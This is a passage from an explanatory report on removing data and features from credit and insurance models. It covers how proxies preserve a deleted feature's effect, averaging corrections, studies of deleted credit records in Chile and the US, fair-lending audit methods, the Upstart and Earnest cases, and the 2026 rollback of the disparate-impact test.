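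The game has one stable outcome, in which the firm removes data imperfectly and the regulator always does some checking. Raising the fine or adding checks improves removal, but each increase helps less than the last. When people ask the firm to delete more data, it removes the data less thoroughly, because thorough removal would reduce its model's accuracy more. Its failures are then easier to detect, so if fines and the number of requests are both high, the regulator can do fewer checks.

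Lin and colleagues also find that the regulator does better by announcing the number of checks in advance. However, they count fines as a benefit to the regulator, and if the regulator cares enough about that revenue, the announcement leads to fewer checks and weaker removal.

The formula overstates the chance of detection when removal is good. Certified removal places two limits on any test. Lin and colleagues derive both but use only one in their game. The table shows the difference for a single check with a 1% false positive rate and $\delta = 0$.

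| $\varepsilon$ | Most that a test can catch under both limits | Detection rate in the game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 10.4% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 63.6% |
| 3 | 20.1% | 95.1% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 99.3% |

The difference affects the game's predictions. Suppose a fine is 20 times the cost of a check and the firm has to delete 5% of its data. With the other values that Lin and colleagues use in their simulations, their equations give an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.14, about seven checks, and a 64% chance of detecting the firm's imperfect removal. Under both limits, seven independent checks with a 1% false positive rate would detect it at most about 8% of the time. They would also wrongly flag a firm that had retrained from scratch about 7% of the time.

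Weaker removal is easier to detect under either calculation, so the general pattern may still hold, but the size of the effects is much less certain. In the simulations, announced checks raised the regulator's payoff by up to 2,549% over that of a regulator who ignores the firm's strategy, but that figure depends on the detection formula. Lin and colleagues also note that the EU and China have changed their auditing in the directions the game predicts, though this is weak support because there are only two cases and they differ in many other ways.

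### Checking a sample of requests

An auditor with access to the lender's files can check individual erasure requests. Suppose the auditor picks 300 at random and confirms that each person's data are missing from the training file and that training on the file reproduces the model in use. If the lender had failed on 1% of all requests, the chance of finding no failures among the 300 would be $0.99^{300}$, or about 4.9%. So if all 300 checks pass, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. If there were 50,000 requests in total, almost 500 could still have failed.

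The calculation assumes that each check would find a failure if there was one. If a check finds only one failure in ten, 300 clean results show only that the failure rate is below about 10%. Membership inference would be a poor choice of check, because a test with a 1% false positive rate would raise about three false alarms in 300 checks even if the lender had handled every request correctly.

The auditor also needs a complete list of erasure requests to sample from. A lender that lost some requests will have left them off its list, so the auditor should also look at complaints and ask customers directly. A computer can check every listed customer number against the training file, leaving the auditor time for harder cases, such as a borrower who appears under two names.

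## Does a model stop using a feature once the feature is deleted?

If a lender deletes a column such as sex and retrains, the resulting reference model may still use information about sex, because the other inputs can carry much of it. Retraining would be enough to erase a single borrower's record.

### How other inputs take over

Suppose a lender has 2,000 past borrowers in two groups of 1,000. In the first group 10% defaulted, and in the second 20% did. The lender also flags certain postcodes, which cover 20% of the first group and 80% of the second. Within each group, people in flagged postcodes defaulted at the same rate as everyone else.

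A model given both the group and the flag predicts 10% for the first group and 20% for the second, regardless of the flag. Then a new rule bars the lender from considering the group, so the lender deletes the group column and retrains the model.

| Postcode | First group | Second group | New prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 200 borrowers, 20 defaults | 800 borrowers, 160 defaults | 18% |
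| Not flagged | 800 borrowers, 80 defaults | 200 borrowers, 40 defaults | 12% |

The average prediction for the first group is now 0.2 × 18% + 0.8 × 12% = 13.2%. For the second group it is 0.8 × 18% + 0.2 × 12% = 16.8%. The gap between the groups was 10 percentage points before the deletion and is now 3.6.

The postcode flag has become a proxy, which is a permitted input, or a combination of inputs, that carries information about a removed feature. This can happen without anyone at the lender intending it, because training gives weight to whatever improves the predictions, and the flag improves them once the group feature is deleted. The deletion also creates errors for individuals. A first-group borrower in a flagged postcode used to get a correct prediction of 10% and now gets 18%.

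There is a simple formula for how much survives when the other inputs matter only as proxies. Let $r(x)$ be the probability that someone with the remaining inputs $x$ belongs to the second group, and let $p$ be that group's share of all borrowers. The surviving share of the gap is

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(r(X))}{p(1-p)}.$$

In the example, $r$ is 0.8 for half the borrowers and 0.2 for the other half, so its variance is 0.09. Dividing by 0.25 gives 0.36, or 3.6 of the 10 points. The formula measures how well the inputs the lender kept predict a borrower's group.

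More proxies make the guess more accurate. Suppose the lender has several flags like the first. Each marks 20% of one group and 80% of the other, and the flags are independent of one another within each group.

| Number of flags | Points of the gap that survive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 |
| 2 | 5.3 |
| 3 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 8.1 |
| 10 | 9.5 |

Weak proxies also add up. A flag that marks 40% of the first group and 60% of the second preserves only 0.4 points on its own, and a reviewer would probably let it pass. Twenty such flags, if independent, preserve 4.9 points. Real inputs overlap a lot, so each extra one usually adds less than this, but a credit file can contain hundreds of them.

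A proxy can also exist only in a combination of inputs. For example, two flags might each mark half of each group, but always match in the first group and always differ in the second. Neither flag alone gives any information about the group, so checking one input at a time would find nothing. A decision tree that splits on one flag and then the other would recover the group perfectly, but a logistic regression that only adds up the two flags would not. Whether a proxy exists therefore depends partly on the type of model.

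Deleting the proxies as well is reasonable when they have little other predictive value. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *Discrimination-free insurance pricing*, give the example of a customer's native language, which may hardly affect insurance claims but can reveal ethnicity. Diabetes is a harder case. It is more common in some ethnic groups, but it also predicts health costs directly, so an insurer that dropped it would lose information it is allowed to use. Most inputs in a credit file are probably also both proxies and useful predictors.

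### Averaging over a fixed mix

Lindholm and other actuarial researchers proposed a correction that keeps such inputs but stops them from acting as proxies. They describe it for insurance prices and note that it applies equally to credit ratings.

Let $\mu(x,d)$ be the prediction of a model that uses both the permitted inputs $x$ and the forbidden feature $d$. If the lender drops $d$ and retrains, the new prediction is

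$$\mu(x)=\sum_d \mu(x,d)\,P(d\mid x).$$

This is an average of the full model's predictions, weighted by how likely each group is for someone with inputs $x$. The proxy effect comes entirely from those weights. In a flagged postcode they are 20% and 80%, which gives 18%. The correction replaces them with weights that are the same for everybody:

$$h(x)=\sum_d \mu(x,d)\,P(d).$$

If the weights are the groups' overall shares, the prediction is 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 20% = 15% in both kinds of postcode, so the gap disappears.

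Everyone gets the same prediction here only because the postcode has no effect of its own. Lindholm and colleagues use an invented health insurance portfolio in which smoking also affects claims. Most of the smokers are women, and women claim more often than men.

| | Smokers | Non-smokers |
|---|---|---|
| Claims per year, women | 0.241 | 0.214 |
| Claims per year, men | 0.167 | 0.159 |
| Prediction after dropping sex | 0.229 | 0.176 |
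| Prediction after averaging | 0.200 | 0.184 |

An insurer that drops sex from its pricing would charge smokers 30% more than non-smokers, although smoking raises claims by only 13% among women and 5% among men. Most of the surcharge is therefore a charge for being a woman. Averaging the prices for women and men reduces it to 9%.

Averaging can also correct the price for smokers upwards. If most smokers were men, a model that left out sex would understate the harm from smoking, because men's lower claims would partly offset it.

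Pope and Sydnor published essentially the same procedure in 2011, as Lindholm and colleagues acknowledge. The later work adds, among other things, a formal definition of a price free of proxy effects, a link to causal inference, and an analysis of what happens to the insurer's total income.

Estimating $\mu(x,d)$ requires data that include $d$. The lender does not need to ask a new applicant about her sex or ethnicity, since the formula gives the same answer either way. But it needs this information about enough past customers to estimate how risk differs between groups. A lender that obeys a ban by never collecting the feature therefore can't use the correction or measure how much of the feature remains in its model.

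Two papers describe partial ways around this. In *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (2022), Lindholm, Richman and colleagues trained a neural network that needs the protected feature for only some customers and predicts it for the rest. On synthetic data, it was about as accurate as an ordinary network when the feature was available for everyone. When the feature was missing for many customers, it did much better than a model that left those customers out. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) covers the case where the insurer gets the sensitive data only in a privacy-protected form. Both methods reduce how much sensitive information a firm has to hold, but they still require some.

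### Objections to the correction

Collecting the data may be the biggest obstacle. Customers could find it strange and intrusive if an insurer asked about their religion or sexual orientation so that it could disregard the answers, and some would lie. Lindholm and colleagues add that collecting the data could be open to legal challenge.

The corrected predictions also may not add up to the actual number of claims. In the health example they total 110.77 claims, while the customers made 112. The insurer could correct this by raising every price by the same amount or the same percentage, or by averaging over a slightly different mix of women and men. Giving women a weight of 48.3%, instead of their actual share of 44.8%, makes the totals match.

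The shortfall can be much larger in lending. The bank in the Shapley example had 1,000 past borrowers and deleted the input for missed payments. In the original model, high card use doubled the predicted risk, whether or not someone had missed a payment. The retrained model predicts 16% for high card use and 2.5% for low, more than a sixfold difference. Averaging the original model's predictions over the overall mix of borrowers instead gives 7.2% and 3.6%, which restores the doubling. But these figures imply only about 43 defaults, and the bank had 52.

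If the bank scales up all its predictions to reach 52, it predicts a default rate of 8.7% for people with high card use. They actually default at 16%, so the bank would lend to them too cheaply, while people with low card use would pay too much and might leave for a competitor. Economists call this adverse selection. A society may accept this to stop lenders from pricing on sex or ethnicity. It is harder to justify when the deleted feature is missed payments, because those are something the borrower did.

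Another objection is that the correction doesn't make the groups' average predictions equal. If one group has lower incomes and income affects repayment, the groups will still differ on average. But requiring equal results can be too strict, as Lindholm, Richman and colleagues argued in *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (2022). They built a statistical example in which the protected feature has no effect on claims once the other inputs are known, so the ordinary price involves no proxy effect. That price still fails the three most popular tests of group fairness.

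One of those tests requires prices to have the same distribution in every group. Suppose a legitimate input is correlated with sex among one insurer's customers but not among another's. To pass the test, the first insurer would have to drop the input, while the second could keep it, even though it predicts claims equally well for both. This simple example doesn't show that group tests are useless, but it does show that average prices can differ between groups even when an insurer uses no proxy.

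An insurer could instead put customers into broader price classes, so that the class reveals less about who is in it. Hansen, Weber and Wüthrich (2026), in *Risk Adequacy and Anti-Discrimination in Insurance Pricing*, prove that when there are finitely many levels of risk, the classes can become only so similar in group composition before some premiums stop matching the customers' risk. They also show that two ways of dividing customers can score equally well on this measure of similarity but require giving up very different amounts of accuracy to achieve the same result for each group.

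Averaging can also fail when the data don't cover every combination of sex and the other inputs. If one input records whether a customer attended a girls' college, the insurer has no data on men who did, so it has no basis for estimating their claims. Lindholm and colleagues suggest leaving the input out or assuming that sex has the same effect at every college, an assumption nobody could check.

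### Mortgages and fintech loans

US lenders leave race and gender out of their models to comply with fair-lending law, but the models can still favour some groups, according to *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025). Two studies use lending data to examine how this might happen.

In *Predictably unequal?*, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) studied US mortgages issued between 2009 and 2013. They predicted which borrowers would default within three years, using logistic regression and a random forest, and left race out of both. About 65% of White and Asian borrowers had a lower predicted risk under the random forest than under logistic regression, compared with about 50% of Black and Hispanic borrowers.

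Fuster and colleagues attribute the changes mainly to the random forest's flexibility in fitting the relationship between the inputs and default, and less to what they call triangulation, in which the model works out people's race from the other inputs. Suppose default risk rises steeply as income falls below a certain level but hardly changes above it. A logistic regression that fits a smoother curve will understate the risk of the poorest borrowers. A random forest will correct this, so a group with more poor borrowers will look riskier on average, even if race has no effect on default and the model has inferred nothing about it.

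This qualifies the postcode example. Deleting a feature can leave proxies behind, but a gap that widens when a lender adopts machine learning is not good evidence that this happened. To find out, researchers have to add the feature back and see how much the predictions change. They can do this for US mortgages because the law requires lenders to record applicants' race. The study is mostly about models, and its estimates of what would happen to interest rates come from a simplified model of the credit market, not from lenders that switched to machine learning. Its data cover only people who got a mortgage.

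Outside mortgages, the main question is often whether a lender may collect the feature at all. In *Antidiscrimination Laws, Artificial Intelligence, and Gender Bias*, Kelley, Ovchinnikov and colleagues (2022) used a large public dataset from a global fintech lender to simulate three kinds of law: one that lets lenders collect applicants' gender and use it in the model, one that lets them collect it but not use it, and one that bans collecting it. For each law, Kelley and colleagues trained traditional statistical models and machine learning models, and measured discrimination and profit.

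In the study summarized in *Anti-discrimination Laws, AI and Gender Bias in Fintech Lending* (Ovchinnikov, 2022), excluding gender from lending models substantially increased discrimination against women and slightly reduced profit. The machine learning models discriminated less than logistic regression, but removing gender made them discriminate more, partly because the automated steps that build and choose inputs then produced a different set of inputs. Lenders that could collect gender without using it as an input had some remedies, such as rebalancing the training data between men and women. Ovchinnikov recommends that lenders collect protected data responsibly and that lawmakers update the laws that prevent them from doing so.

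A ban on using gender can hurt the group it is meant to protect if that group repays better than others. Suppose women default at 8% and men at 12%, the groups are the same size, and the data contains no proxies for gender. After the lender deletes gender, the model predicts a 10% default rate for everyone. If the lender's cut-off is 9%, it now declines women it would have approved.

In the postcode example, by contrast, deleting the feature helps the group with the higher default rate on average. Its average prediction falls from 20% to 16.8%, and putting the feature back would raise it again. Whether a forbidden feature should return to the model therefore depends on which group repays better and on what someone means by discrimination, and Kelley and colleagues' simulation doesn't show that every such feature should. Because their result is simulated from one lender's data, it also gives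 little evidence of how lenders would behave under each law.

### Sex in European insurance

The EU's ban on using sex to set insurance premiums is probably the best-known feature removal in finance. A 2004 directive required equal treatment of men and women but let member states exempt insurers whose statistics justified a difference. In the *Test-Achats* case, the EU Court of Justice struck down the exemption, effective 21 December 2012.

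Since then, a man and a woman who give an insurer the same answers must get the same quote for a new policy. How far average prices for men and women converge depends on what else the insurer asks. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *Insurance Pricing*, describe the EU rule as a ban on direct and indirect pricing by sex. But the European Commission's guidelines still allow an input that is a genuine risk factor, even if it is correlated with sex. Insurers had an incentive to look for such inputs, and Lindholm and colleagues cite a 2012 paper by Guillén suggesting that insurers could use them as proxies.

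The guidelines also say that some measurements mean different things for men and women. Men normally have a higher waist-to-hip ratio, so an insurer that applied one scale to everyone would misjudge the health of one sex. To avoid pricing on sex, the insurer has to adjust the ratio for it, which requires knowing the customer's sex.

Lindholm and colleagues simulated 100,000 health insurance customers to see how a pricing model would respond to a ban on using sex. Only women aged 20 to 40 had childbirth costs, and 80% of smokers were women. A neural network trained without data on customers' sex charged smokers more for childbirth, because smoking acted as a proxy for sex. A much cruder model that predicted childbirth costs badly had the same kind of proxy effect, so a poor fit doesn't prevent it.

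Real data provide evidence of a similar effect, though for ethnicity rather than sex. City, University of London (2023) reported that Lindholm and colleagues applied standard pricing models to a motor insurance portfolio. Under these models, young members of one ethnic minority would have paid more than if ethnicity had no direct or indirect influence on prices.

All of this concerns what pricing models would charge, not what happened to men's and women's premiums after 2012, which also depended on competition and on who kept buying insurance. Lindholm and colleagues suggest that cheaper cover for young men could put more dangerous drivers on the road, and that insurers could replace sex with data on how people drive, which would reflect risk better but intrude more on privacy. These are predictions, and the ban alone can't show how much of the old difference the proxies in insurers' models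 preserved.

### Deleted defaults in Chile

In 2012 Chile made its credit bureaus stop reporting many people's past defaults. Liberman, Neilson and colleagues (2018), in *The Equilibrium Effects of Information Deletion*, had data on all of the country's bank borrowers and on the deleted records, so they could study both the models and the market. Another version of the study, *The Equilibrium Effects of Asymmetric Information*, reports that the deletion covered 2.8 million people with relatively small defaults, who made up 21% of adults and about 67% of borrowers in default.

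The researchers trained models to predict each borrower's default risk with and without the deleted records. The difference between the two predictions measures how much the deletion changed what a lender could infer about that borrower.

Suppose 20 of 100 similar borrowers have an old default, and they default again at a rate of 20%, compared with 5% for the other 80. If lenders delete the record of old defaults and the other inputs can't replace it, they can't tell the two groups apart, and all 100 borrowers get a predicted default rate of 8%. The 20 with an old default then look much safer, and the other 80 look somewhat riskier even though nobody deleted anything about them.

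Liberman and colleagues found that predicted risk fell most for poorer people with a past default and a short borrowing history, and rose most for poorer people with a short history and no default. A short history probably matters because it contains few other records that could stand in for the deleted one. Someone with ten years of late payments on several loans would still look risky after the default was deleted.

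After the deletion, people whose predicted risk rose borrowed 6.4% less, and people whose predicted risk fell borrowed 11.8% more. Total borrowing fell by 3.5%, so the 11.8% increase must have applied to a smaller amount of borrowing than the 6.4% drop did. When the researchers put these results into an economic model of borrowing, the deletion left people worse off overall under various assumptions about how lenders set prices.

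The Chilean study is therefore good evidence that removing a feature can change actual decisions. The change in predictions was measured in the researchers' models, not the banks', but the banks' lending is unlikely to have followed those predictions unless the deletion affected the banks' own assessments. The study also shows that a successful removal can harm third parties. The people who lost credit were mostly poor, had done nothing wrong, and had no way of knowing why a bank now considered them riskier.

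### Public records and medical debt in the United States

In 2017, US credit bureaus removed public records other than bankruptcies, mainly court judgments and tax debts, from people's credit reports. *The Equilibrium Effect of Information in Consumer Credit Markets* found that, a year later, people whose public records were removed were 1.2 percentage points more likely to have a credit card and 0.5 points more likely to have a car loan. Their credit card limits rose by 6%, and so did their card debt.

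Among people who had never had a public record, credit shifted away from those in parts of the market where such records had been common and towards those in parts where they had been rare. This looks like the postcode example in a real market. Lenders who can no longer see who has a court judgment can still see who belongs to a segment where judgments are common, and they may treat everyone in it as a little riskier. The study observed lending, not the lenders' models, so it can't show which inputs replaced the records or whether any lender retrained a model in response.

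The result was quite different for medical debt. In 2022, the three big US credit bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, announced that they would remove tens of billions of dollars of it from credit reports, starting that July (Adamczyk, *Tens of billions in medical debt to be removed from credit reports*, 2022). In April 2023 they also stopped reporting medical debts below $500. By August 2023, 5% of adults with a credit report had a medical debt on it, down from almost 14% two years earlier (The Lund Report, *Medical debt is disappearing from Americans’ credit reports, lifting scores*, 2023).

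Early figures suggested a large benefit. The Urban Institute, a US research organisation, compared people's credit scores before and after the change. Among people with medical debt in collections, the average score rose from 585 to 615 (RevCycleIntelligence, *Consumer Credit Scores Improve After Medical Debt is Wiped from Reports*). The institute estimated that scores had improved significantly for about 27 million people (BenefitsPRO, 2023).

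A before-and-after comparison also picks up everything else that changed. VantageScore, one of the two main US scoring companies, stopped counting medical debt of any size in January 2023, and some people's finances would have recovered anyway. To isolate the effect of the deletion, Duarte, Fonseca and colleagues compared people with debts just below and just above $500 in *The Effects of Deleting Medical Debt from Consumer Credit Reports* (2026). A $490 debt was deleted while a $510 debt stayed on the report, but the people who owed them were otherwise much alike.

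The deletion reduced reported medical collections by 61%, and Duarte and colleagues found no benefit from it over the next two years. The outcomes in an earlier version of the study included credit scores, credit limits, repayment and payday borrowing. Lown Institute's *The paradox of medical debt relief* gives the average difference in scores as 0.7 points, too small to distinguish from zero. A comparison of debts around $500 can't reveal much about someone whose $5,000 hospital bill disappears or who loses several debts at once.

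Duarte and colleagues also built their own scoring models, in which medical debts of any size added very little to the predictions. This explains the result better than proxies do, because deleting a feature that hardly affected the predictions will hardly change them, even if no other input acts as a proxy for it. An auditor who compared scores before and after a deletion could not tell whether the feature had mattered little or had mattered a lot and been completely replaced by other inputs. To tell, the auditor would have to know how well the other inputs predict default without the feature and how well they predict the feature itself.

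Higher credit scores don't necessarily lead to more lending. If a scoring formula subtracts points for a debt in collections, deleting the record of the debt raises the person's score without making them more likely to repay. If lenders notice that people who score 615 now default as often as people who scored 585 used to, they can raise their cut-offs.

The US government nevertheless tried to extend the removal to all medical debt. The 19th (2025) reported in January that a final federal rule would affect more than 15 million people and raise their credit scores by an estimated 20 points on average. By June the Trump administration had joined the plaintiffs in asking a court to cancel the rule, according to Gies College of Business (2025), and the court did so in July. Duarte and colleagues' models suggest that the rule would have changed lenders' predictions very little, since the larger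 debts it covered were not much more informative than the small ones.

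## How do fair-lending audits look for traces of a forbidden feature?

A lender that has deleted race or sex from its model can check whether the model still produces different results for different groups. In the United States, lenders have done this largely because of a legal doctrine called disparate impact, or the effects test. It can make a neutral lending policy illegal if the policy disproportionately hurts a protected group, unless the policy meets a legitimate business need and no less harmful policy would meet it about as well. The federal consumer regulator dropped the effects test from its main credit rule in July 2026, but the methods auditors developed for it still work.

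### Estimating each applicant's group

US mortgage lenders record applicants' race, but federal rules generally stop lenders from asking about it for other consumer loans. To compare racial groups in those loans, an auditor has to estimate each applicant's race, commonly from their surname and address.

Suppose 40% of people with an applicant's surname are Black, and her neighbourhood is home to 0.03% of the country's Black population and 0.01% of everyone else. The surname alone gives odds of 0.4 to 0.6 that she is Black. The neighbourhood triples those odds to 2 to 1, a probability of 67%. In general,

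$$P(g \mid s, a) \propto P(g \mid s)\,P(a \mid g),$$

where $g$ is the group, $s$ the surname and $a$ the address. The method assumes that people in the same group live in the same places whatever their surname. The auditor can then give each applicant the label of the likeliest group, or count this applicant as two-thirds of a Black applicant.

### Comparing approvals and prices

The adverse impact ratio is the approval rate of the protected group divided by that of the comparison group. If a lender approves 420 of 1,000 Black applicants and 600 of 1,000 white applicants, the ratio is 42% divided by 60%, or 0.70. Auditors often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. They borrowed that convention from employment law, but lending law sets no such threshold.

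The number of applicants also matters. A gap of 18 percentage points is very unlikely to be due to chance if each group has 1,000 applicants, but it would fall just short of the usual standard for statistical significance if each had 50. For prices, the auditor compares the interest rates of approved borrowers, preferably on similar loans, because rates could differ simply because one group takes out longer loans.

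Wrong labels can bias the ratio in either direction.

| | White approval rate | Black approval rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| True groups | 60% | 42% | 0.70 |
| 15% of each group mislabelled at random | 57.3% | 44.7% | 0.78 |
| 200 better-off Black applicants labelled white | 60% | 37.5% | 0.63 |

Random errors mix the two groups together and make the lender look fairer than it is. But the errors from guessing race by surname and address aren't random. In the last row, the auditor has mislabelled 200 Black applicants who live in mostly white neighbourhoods, 120 of whom were approved. The people still labelled Black have a lower approval rate than Black applicants as a whole, so the lender looks less fair than it is.

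### Testing the inputs

A low ratio doesn't show that a model still uses race, because the groups may differ in income or debt. The auditor can look for proxies by training a second model to predict each applicant's group from the credit inputs. If it predicts well, the inputs contain a lot of information about the group, but some of them may also legitimately predict default.

A more informative test is whether an input predicts default among people in the same group. The postcode flag from the earlier example would fail this test because it had no relationship to default within either group.

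Estimated labels weaken this test. Suppose the auditor mislabels 10% of each group at random. Among people labelled as members of the first group, those in flagged postcodes then default at 13.1%, compared with 10.3% for the rest. A pure proxy therefore looks like a genuine predictor, because more of the flagged people actually belong to the second group, which defaults more often. Estimating labels from addresses also makes the test partly circular, because a postcode then predicts the label better than it predicts the person's actual race.

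### Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

A less discriminatory alternative is a model that serves the lender's purpose about as well with smaller differences between protected groups. The auditor can look for one by dropping inputs, changing the training settings, or adding a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

$$L(\theta) + \lambda\,G(\theta).$$

$\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $L$ is its prediction error, $G$ is the gap between groups, and $\lambda$ sets how much the gap counts. Trying many values of $\lambda$ produces a range of models, and the auditor compares their accuracy and adverse impact ratios.

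Deciding what "about as well" means is the hard part. Suppose a lender has 10,000 white and 10,000 Black applicants. Its current model approves 6,000 white and 4,200 Black applicants. An alternative approves 5,700 and 4,500, which raises the ratio of Black to white approval rates from 0.70 to 0.79. Each model approves 10,200 people, and 9,200 of them are the same. Of the 1,000 people only the current model approves, 100 default, compared with 120 of the 1,000 only the alternative approves.

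If the models were equally good, chance would produce a difference of at least 20 defaults about 15% of the time. The auditor can fairly say the data don't show that the alternative is worse, but the lender can reply that the same data are compatible with up to 47 extra defaults. In practice the evidence is often weaker, because a lender doesn't know whether the people it declined would have repaid.

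### The Upstart monitorship

This kind of disagreement ended the best-documented audit of an AI lending model. Upstart, an online consumer lender in California, agreed with two advocacy groups, the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center, to be monitored by the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax. The firm released four public reports, starting with *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021). Two other firms, Sentrana and BLDS, worked with the lawyers.

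The monitor could test a recent version of Upstart's own model, which few outsiders get to do. For its third report, in September 2022, it tested whether the model had an adverse impact on any protected group and whether an alternative would perform comparably. It found one that would probably have been viable. But according to Relman Colfax, Upstart had updated its model before the monitor finished, so the monitor recommended that the company apply the same methods to its current and future models instead. An audit covers only the version tested, which the lender may replace before the auditor reports.

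Relman Colfax's final report (2024) found no quantitative evidence that the model's variables acted as close proxies for protected groups, but it did find lower approval rates for Black applicants. It found no disparities in prices, according to the Student Borrower Protection Center's *LDF, SBPC and Upstart Announce Final Monitorship Report* (2024). The findings on proxies and approvals can both be true, because legitimate predictors of default can differ between groups and weak proxies can add up.

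National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities* reported that Upstart called the approval gap "an industry-wide challenge driven by decades of racial inequities, including credit scores". Those inequities may explain the gap, but another model might still have narrowed it without performing much worse.

The company adopted nearly all of the monitor's recommendations but rejected the alternative model, saying it would make predictions unacceptably less accurate. The monitor, Relman Colfax, had recommended allowing for uncertainty about how any model will perform. American Banker's *In AI-based lending, is there an accuracy vs. fairness tradeoff?* quotes the monitor questioning tests that accept an alternative only if its performance is "exactly equal" to that of the existing model. The monitor has a good point, because a lender using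 that standard would almost never have to change its model. Still, the lender bears the losses if a small measured difference turns out to be real.

Upstart proposed its own alternative, which it said could substantially reduce the approval gap. The monitor didn't validate this claim, and the parties ended at an impasse. The monitor could recommend a model but couldn't require Upstart to use it.

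### Massachusetts and Earnest

State enforcers can demand more. In July 2025, the student-loan company Earnest settled with Massachusetts, agreeing to pay $2.5 million under the Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance* while denying that it had broken the law.

Earnest's refinancing model gave applicants a subscore based on their college's cohort default rate, a federal figure for how often a college's former students default on their loans. The state alleged that this subscore penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. It also challenged a rule that automatically rejected non-citizens without a green card before anyone assessed whether they could repay.

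Earnest had stopped using the default rate in its refinancing model in September 2017 and dropped the immigration rule by the end of June 2023, so the settlement mainly prevents it from resuming these two practices. Earnest may not use the default rate or a school's rank as an input in any current or future model. It must also ensure that no model replicates the immigration rule.

These bans need different checks. An auditor can verify the first by reading the list of inputs, but a model could comply and still use the applicant's degree type or another input that carries similar information. The second covers what a model does, so the auditor would have to look at how it treats applicants without green cards. The state also alleged that Earnest had designed its model for new student loans at least partly to replicate earlier refinancing decisions. A model trained to copy decisions can reproduce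 the effect of an input it never receives.

The settlement requires Earnest to test its models and automatic rejection rules for fair lending every year, and again after events such as a model update. Earnest must also keep an inventory that records each model's training data, parameters and dates of use. A bank would need much the same information to trace an erased record.

Earnest's first compliance report is due within about 11 months, followed by annual reports for three years, and the state can ask for the underlying data. But Earnest may do the testing itself, and the settlement doesn't specify a statistic or a passing score. It also doesn't require a test of whether other inputs have replaced the default rate, so Earnest could comply without measuring how much of the old variable's effect remains.

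### The end of the effects test

Massachusetts relied partly on the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) has since concluded, in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), that the Act covers only intentional discrimination. It removed the effects test from Regulation B, the rule that implements the Act, effective 21 July 2026.

The Bureau kept liability for neutral criteria that function as proxies, but only if a lender "designed or applied" them "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people because of a protected characteristic. Under the amended rule, for example, a lender would still be liable for choosing a postcode flag to exclude Black applicants, but not for choosing one that unintentionally had that effect.

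The Bureau's main reason is the wording of the Act, which bans discrimination "on the basis of" race, sex and other characteristics. The Supreme Court has accepted disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, but that law also bans practices that "otherwise make unavailable" a home, and this phrase refers to an effect. The Bureau found no similar language in the credit law. It argued that earlier regulators had relied only on records of what members of Congress intended.

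The Bureau also worried that the effects test pushes lenders to avoid unequal results by taking race into account, which could violate the Constitution. It thought lenders might avoid innovative policies for fear of liability, and that the burden of the test could discourage them from using AI models that would expand credit.

Most of the roughly 64,500 comments on the proposal opposed it. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) sets out the main objections. When Congress expanded the Act in 1976, a Senate report cited *Griggs*, the 1971 employment case that established disparate impact. Congress later rejected bills in 1995 and 1997 that would have limited the Act to intentional discrimination. The Alliance adds that the Bureau gave no example of racial balancing from the fifty years of the effects test. Fair-lending reviews have instead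 led lenders to change policies such as their treatment of non-taxable income. The critics also argue that automated models can reproduce past discrimination without anyone intending it.

The Supreme Court has never decided whether this Act allows disparate-impact claims. By the Bureau's count, two federal appeals courts have accepted such claims with little discussion, and two others have assumed without deciding that the Act allows them.

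On the practical question, the critics are right that the amount of credit isn't fixed, since a lender that finds more people who will repay can approve more loans. But the Bureau's concern also has some basis, because the alternative model in the example above approves 300 fewer white applicants while keeping total approvals the same, and the auditor chose it partly because of its results by race.

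### Lawsuits and state rules

The Alliance filed its case in Washington, D.C., on 27 May 2026, together with an advocacy group and two audit firms, SolasAI and BLDS. The audit firms have a financial interest, because they say they have lost work as lenders respond to the new rule. According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), the plaintiffs didn't ask the court to suspend the rule while the case continues, and the last briefs are due on 12 January 2027. According to the blog, the case will probably reach the Supreme Court, where the conservative majority may well side with the Bureau.

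The National Urban League and an association of community development groups filed a second case in Massachusetts on 29 October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). They argue that credit discrimination persists, sometimes in new forms in AI-based products, and that the rule abandons a tool for reducing it.

Under the amended rule, disparate-impact liability remains for mortgages, which the Fair Housing Act still covers. *CFPB sued over new rule that would weaken fair-lending laws* (National Mortgage News) reported that banks would no longer be legally required to test their AI algorithms for accidental bias, which is an overstatement for mortgages. Federal enforcement has weakened more broadly, however. *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026) reported that the Federal Trade Commission also stopped enforcing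 disparate-impact claims in August 2026.

Some states have their own rules. New Jersey's disparate-impact rule took effect in late 2025, and lawyers for the Mortgage Bankers Association, a trade group, have called it the most expansive in the country (Lee, 2026, *MBA files lawsuit to halt New Jersey's disparate-impact rules*). The association asked a federal court in September 2026 to strike it down. It argues that the rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*), which is much the same objection that the CFPB raised. Massachusetts can still use its consumer protection law, but part of its case against Earnest depended on the older reading of the federal Act.

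### Proving intent

Under the effects test, an auditor could build much of a case from the model's behaviour, by showing that the groups had different results and that another model would have done about as well with a smaller gap. The auditor didn't have to find out why the lender had chosen its inputs. Under an intent test, the auditor has to show that someone at the lender chose or used an input in order to favour or disfavour a group.

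In the postcode example, the flag preserved part of the gap between the groups, though no one planned it. An auditor could show that the effect of the deleted feature remains but still have no case under the amended Regulation B.

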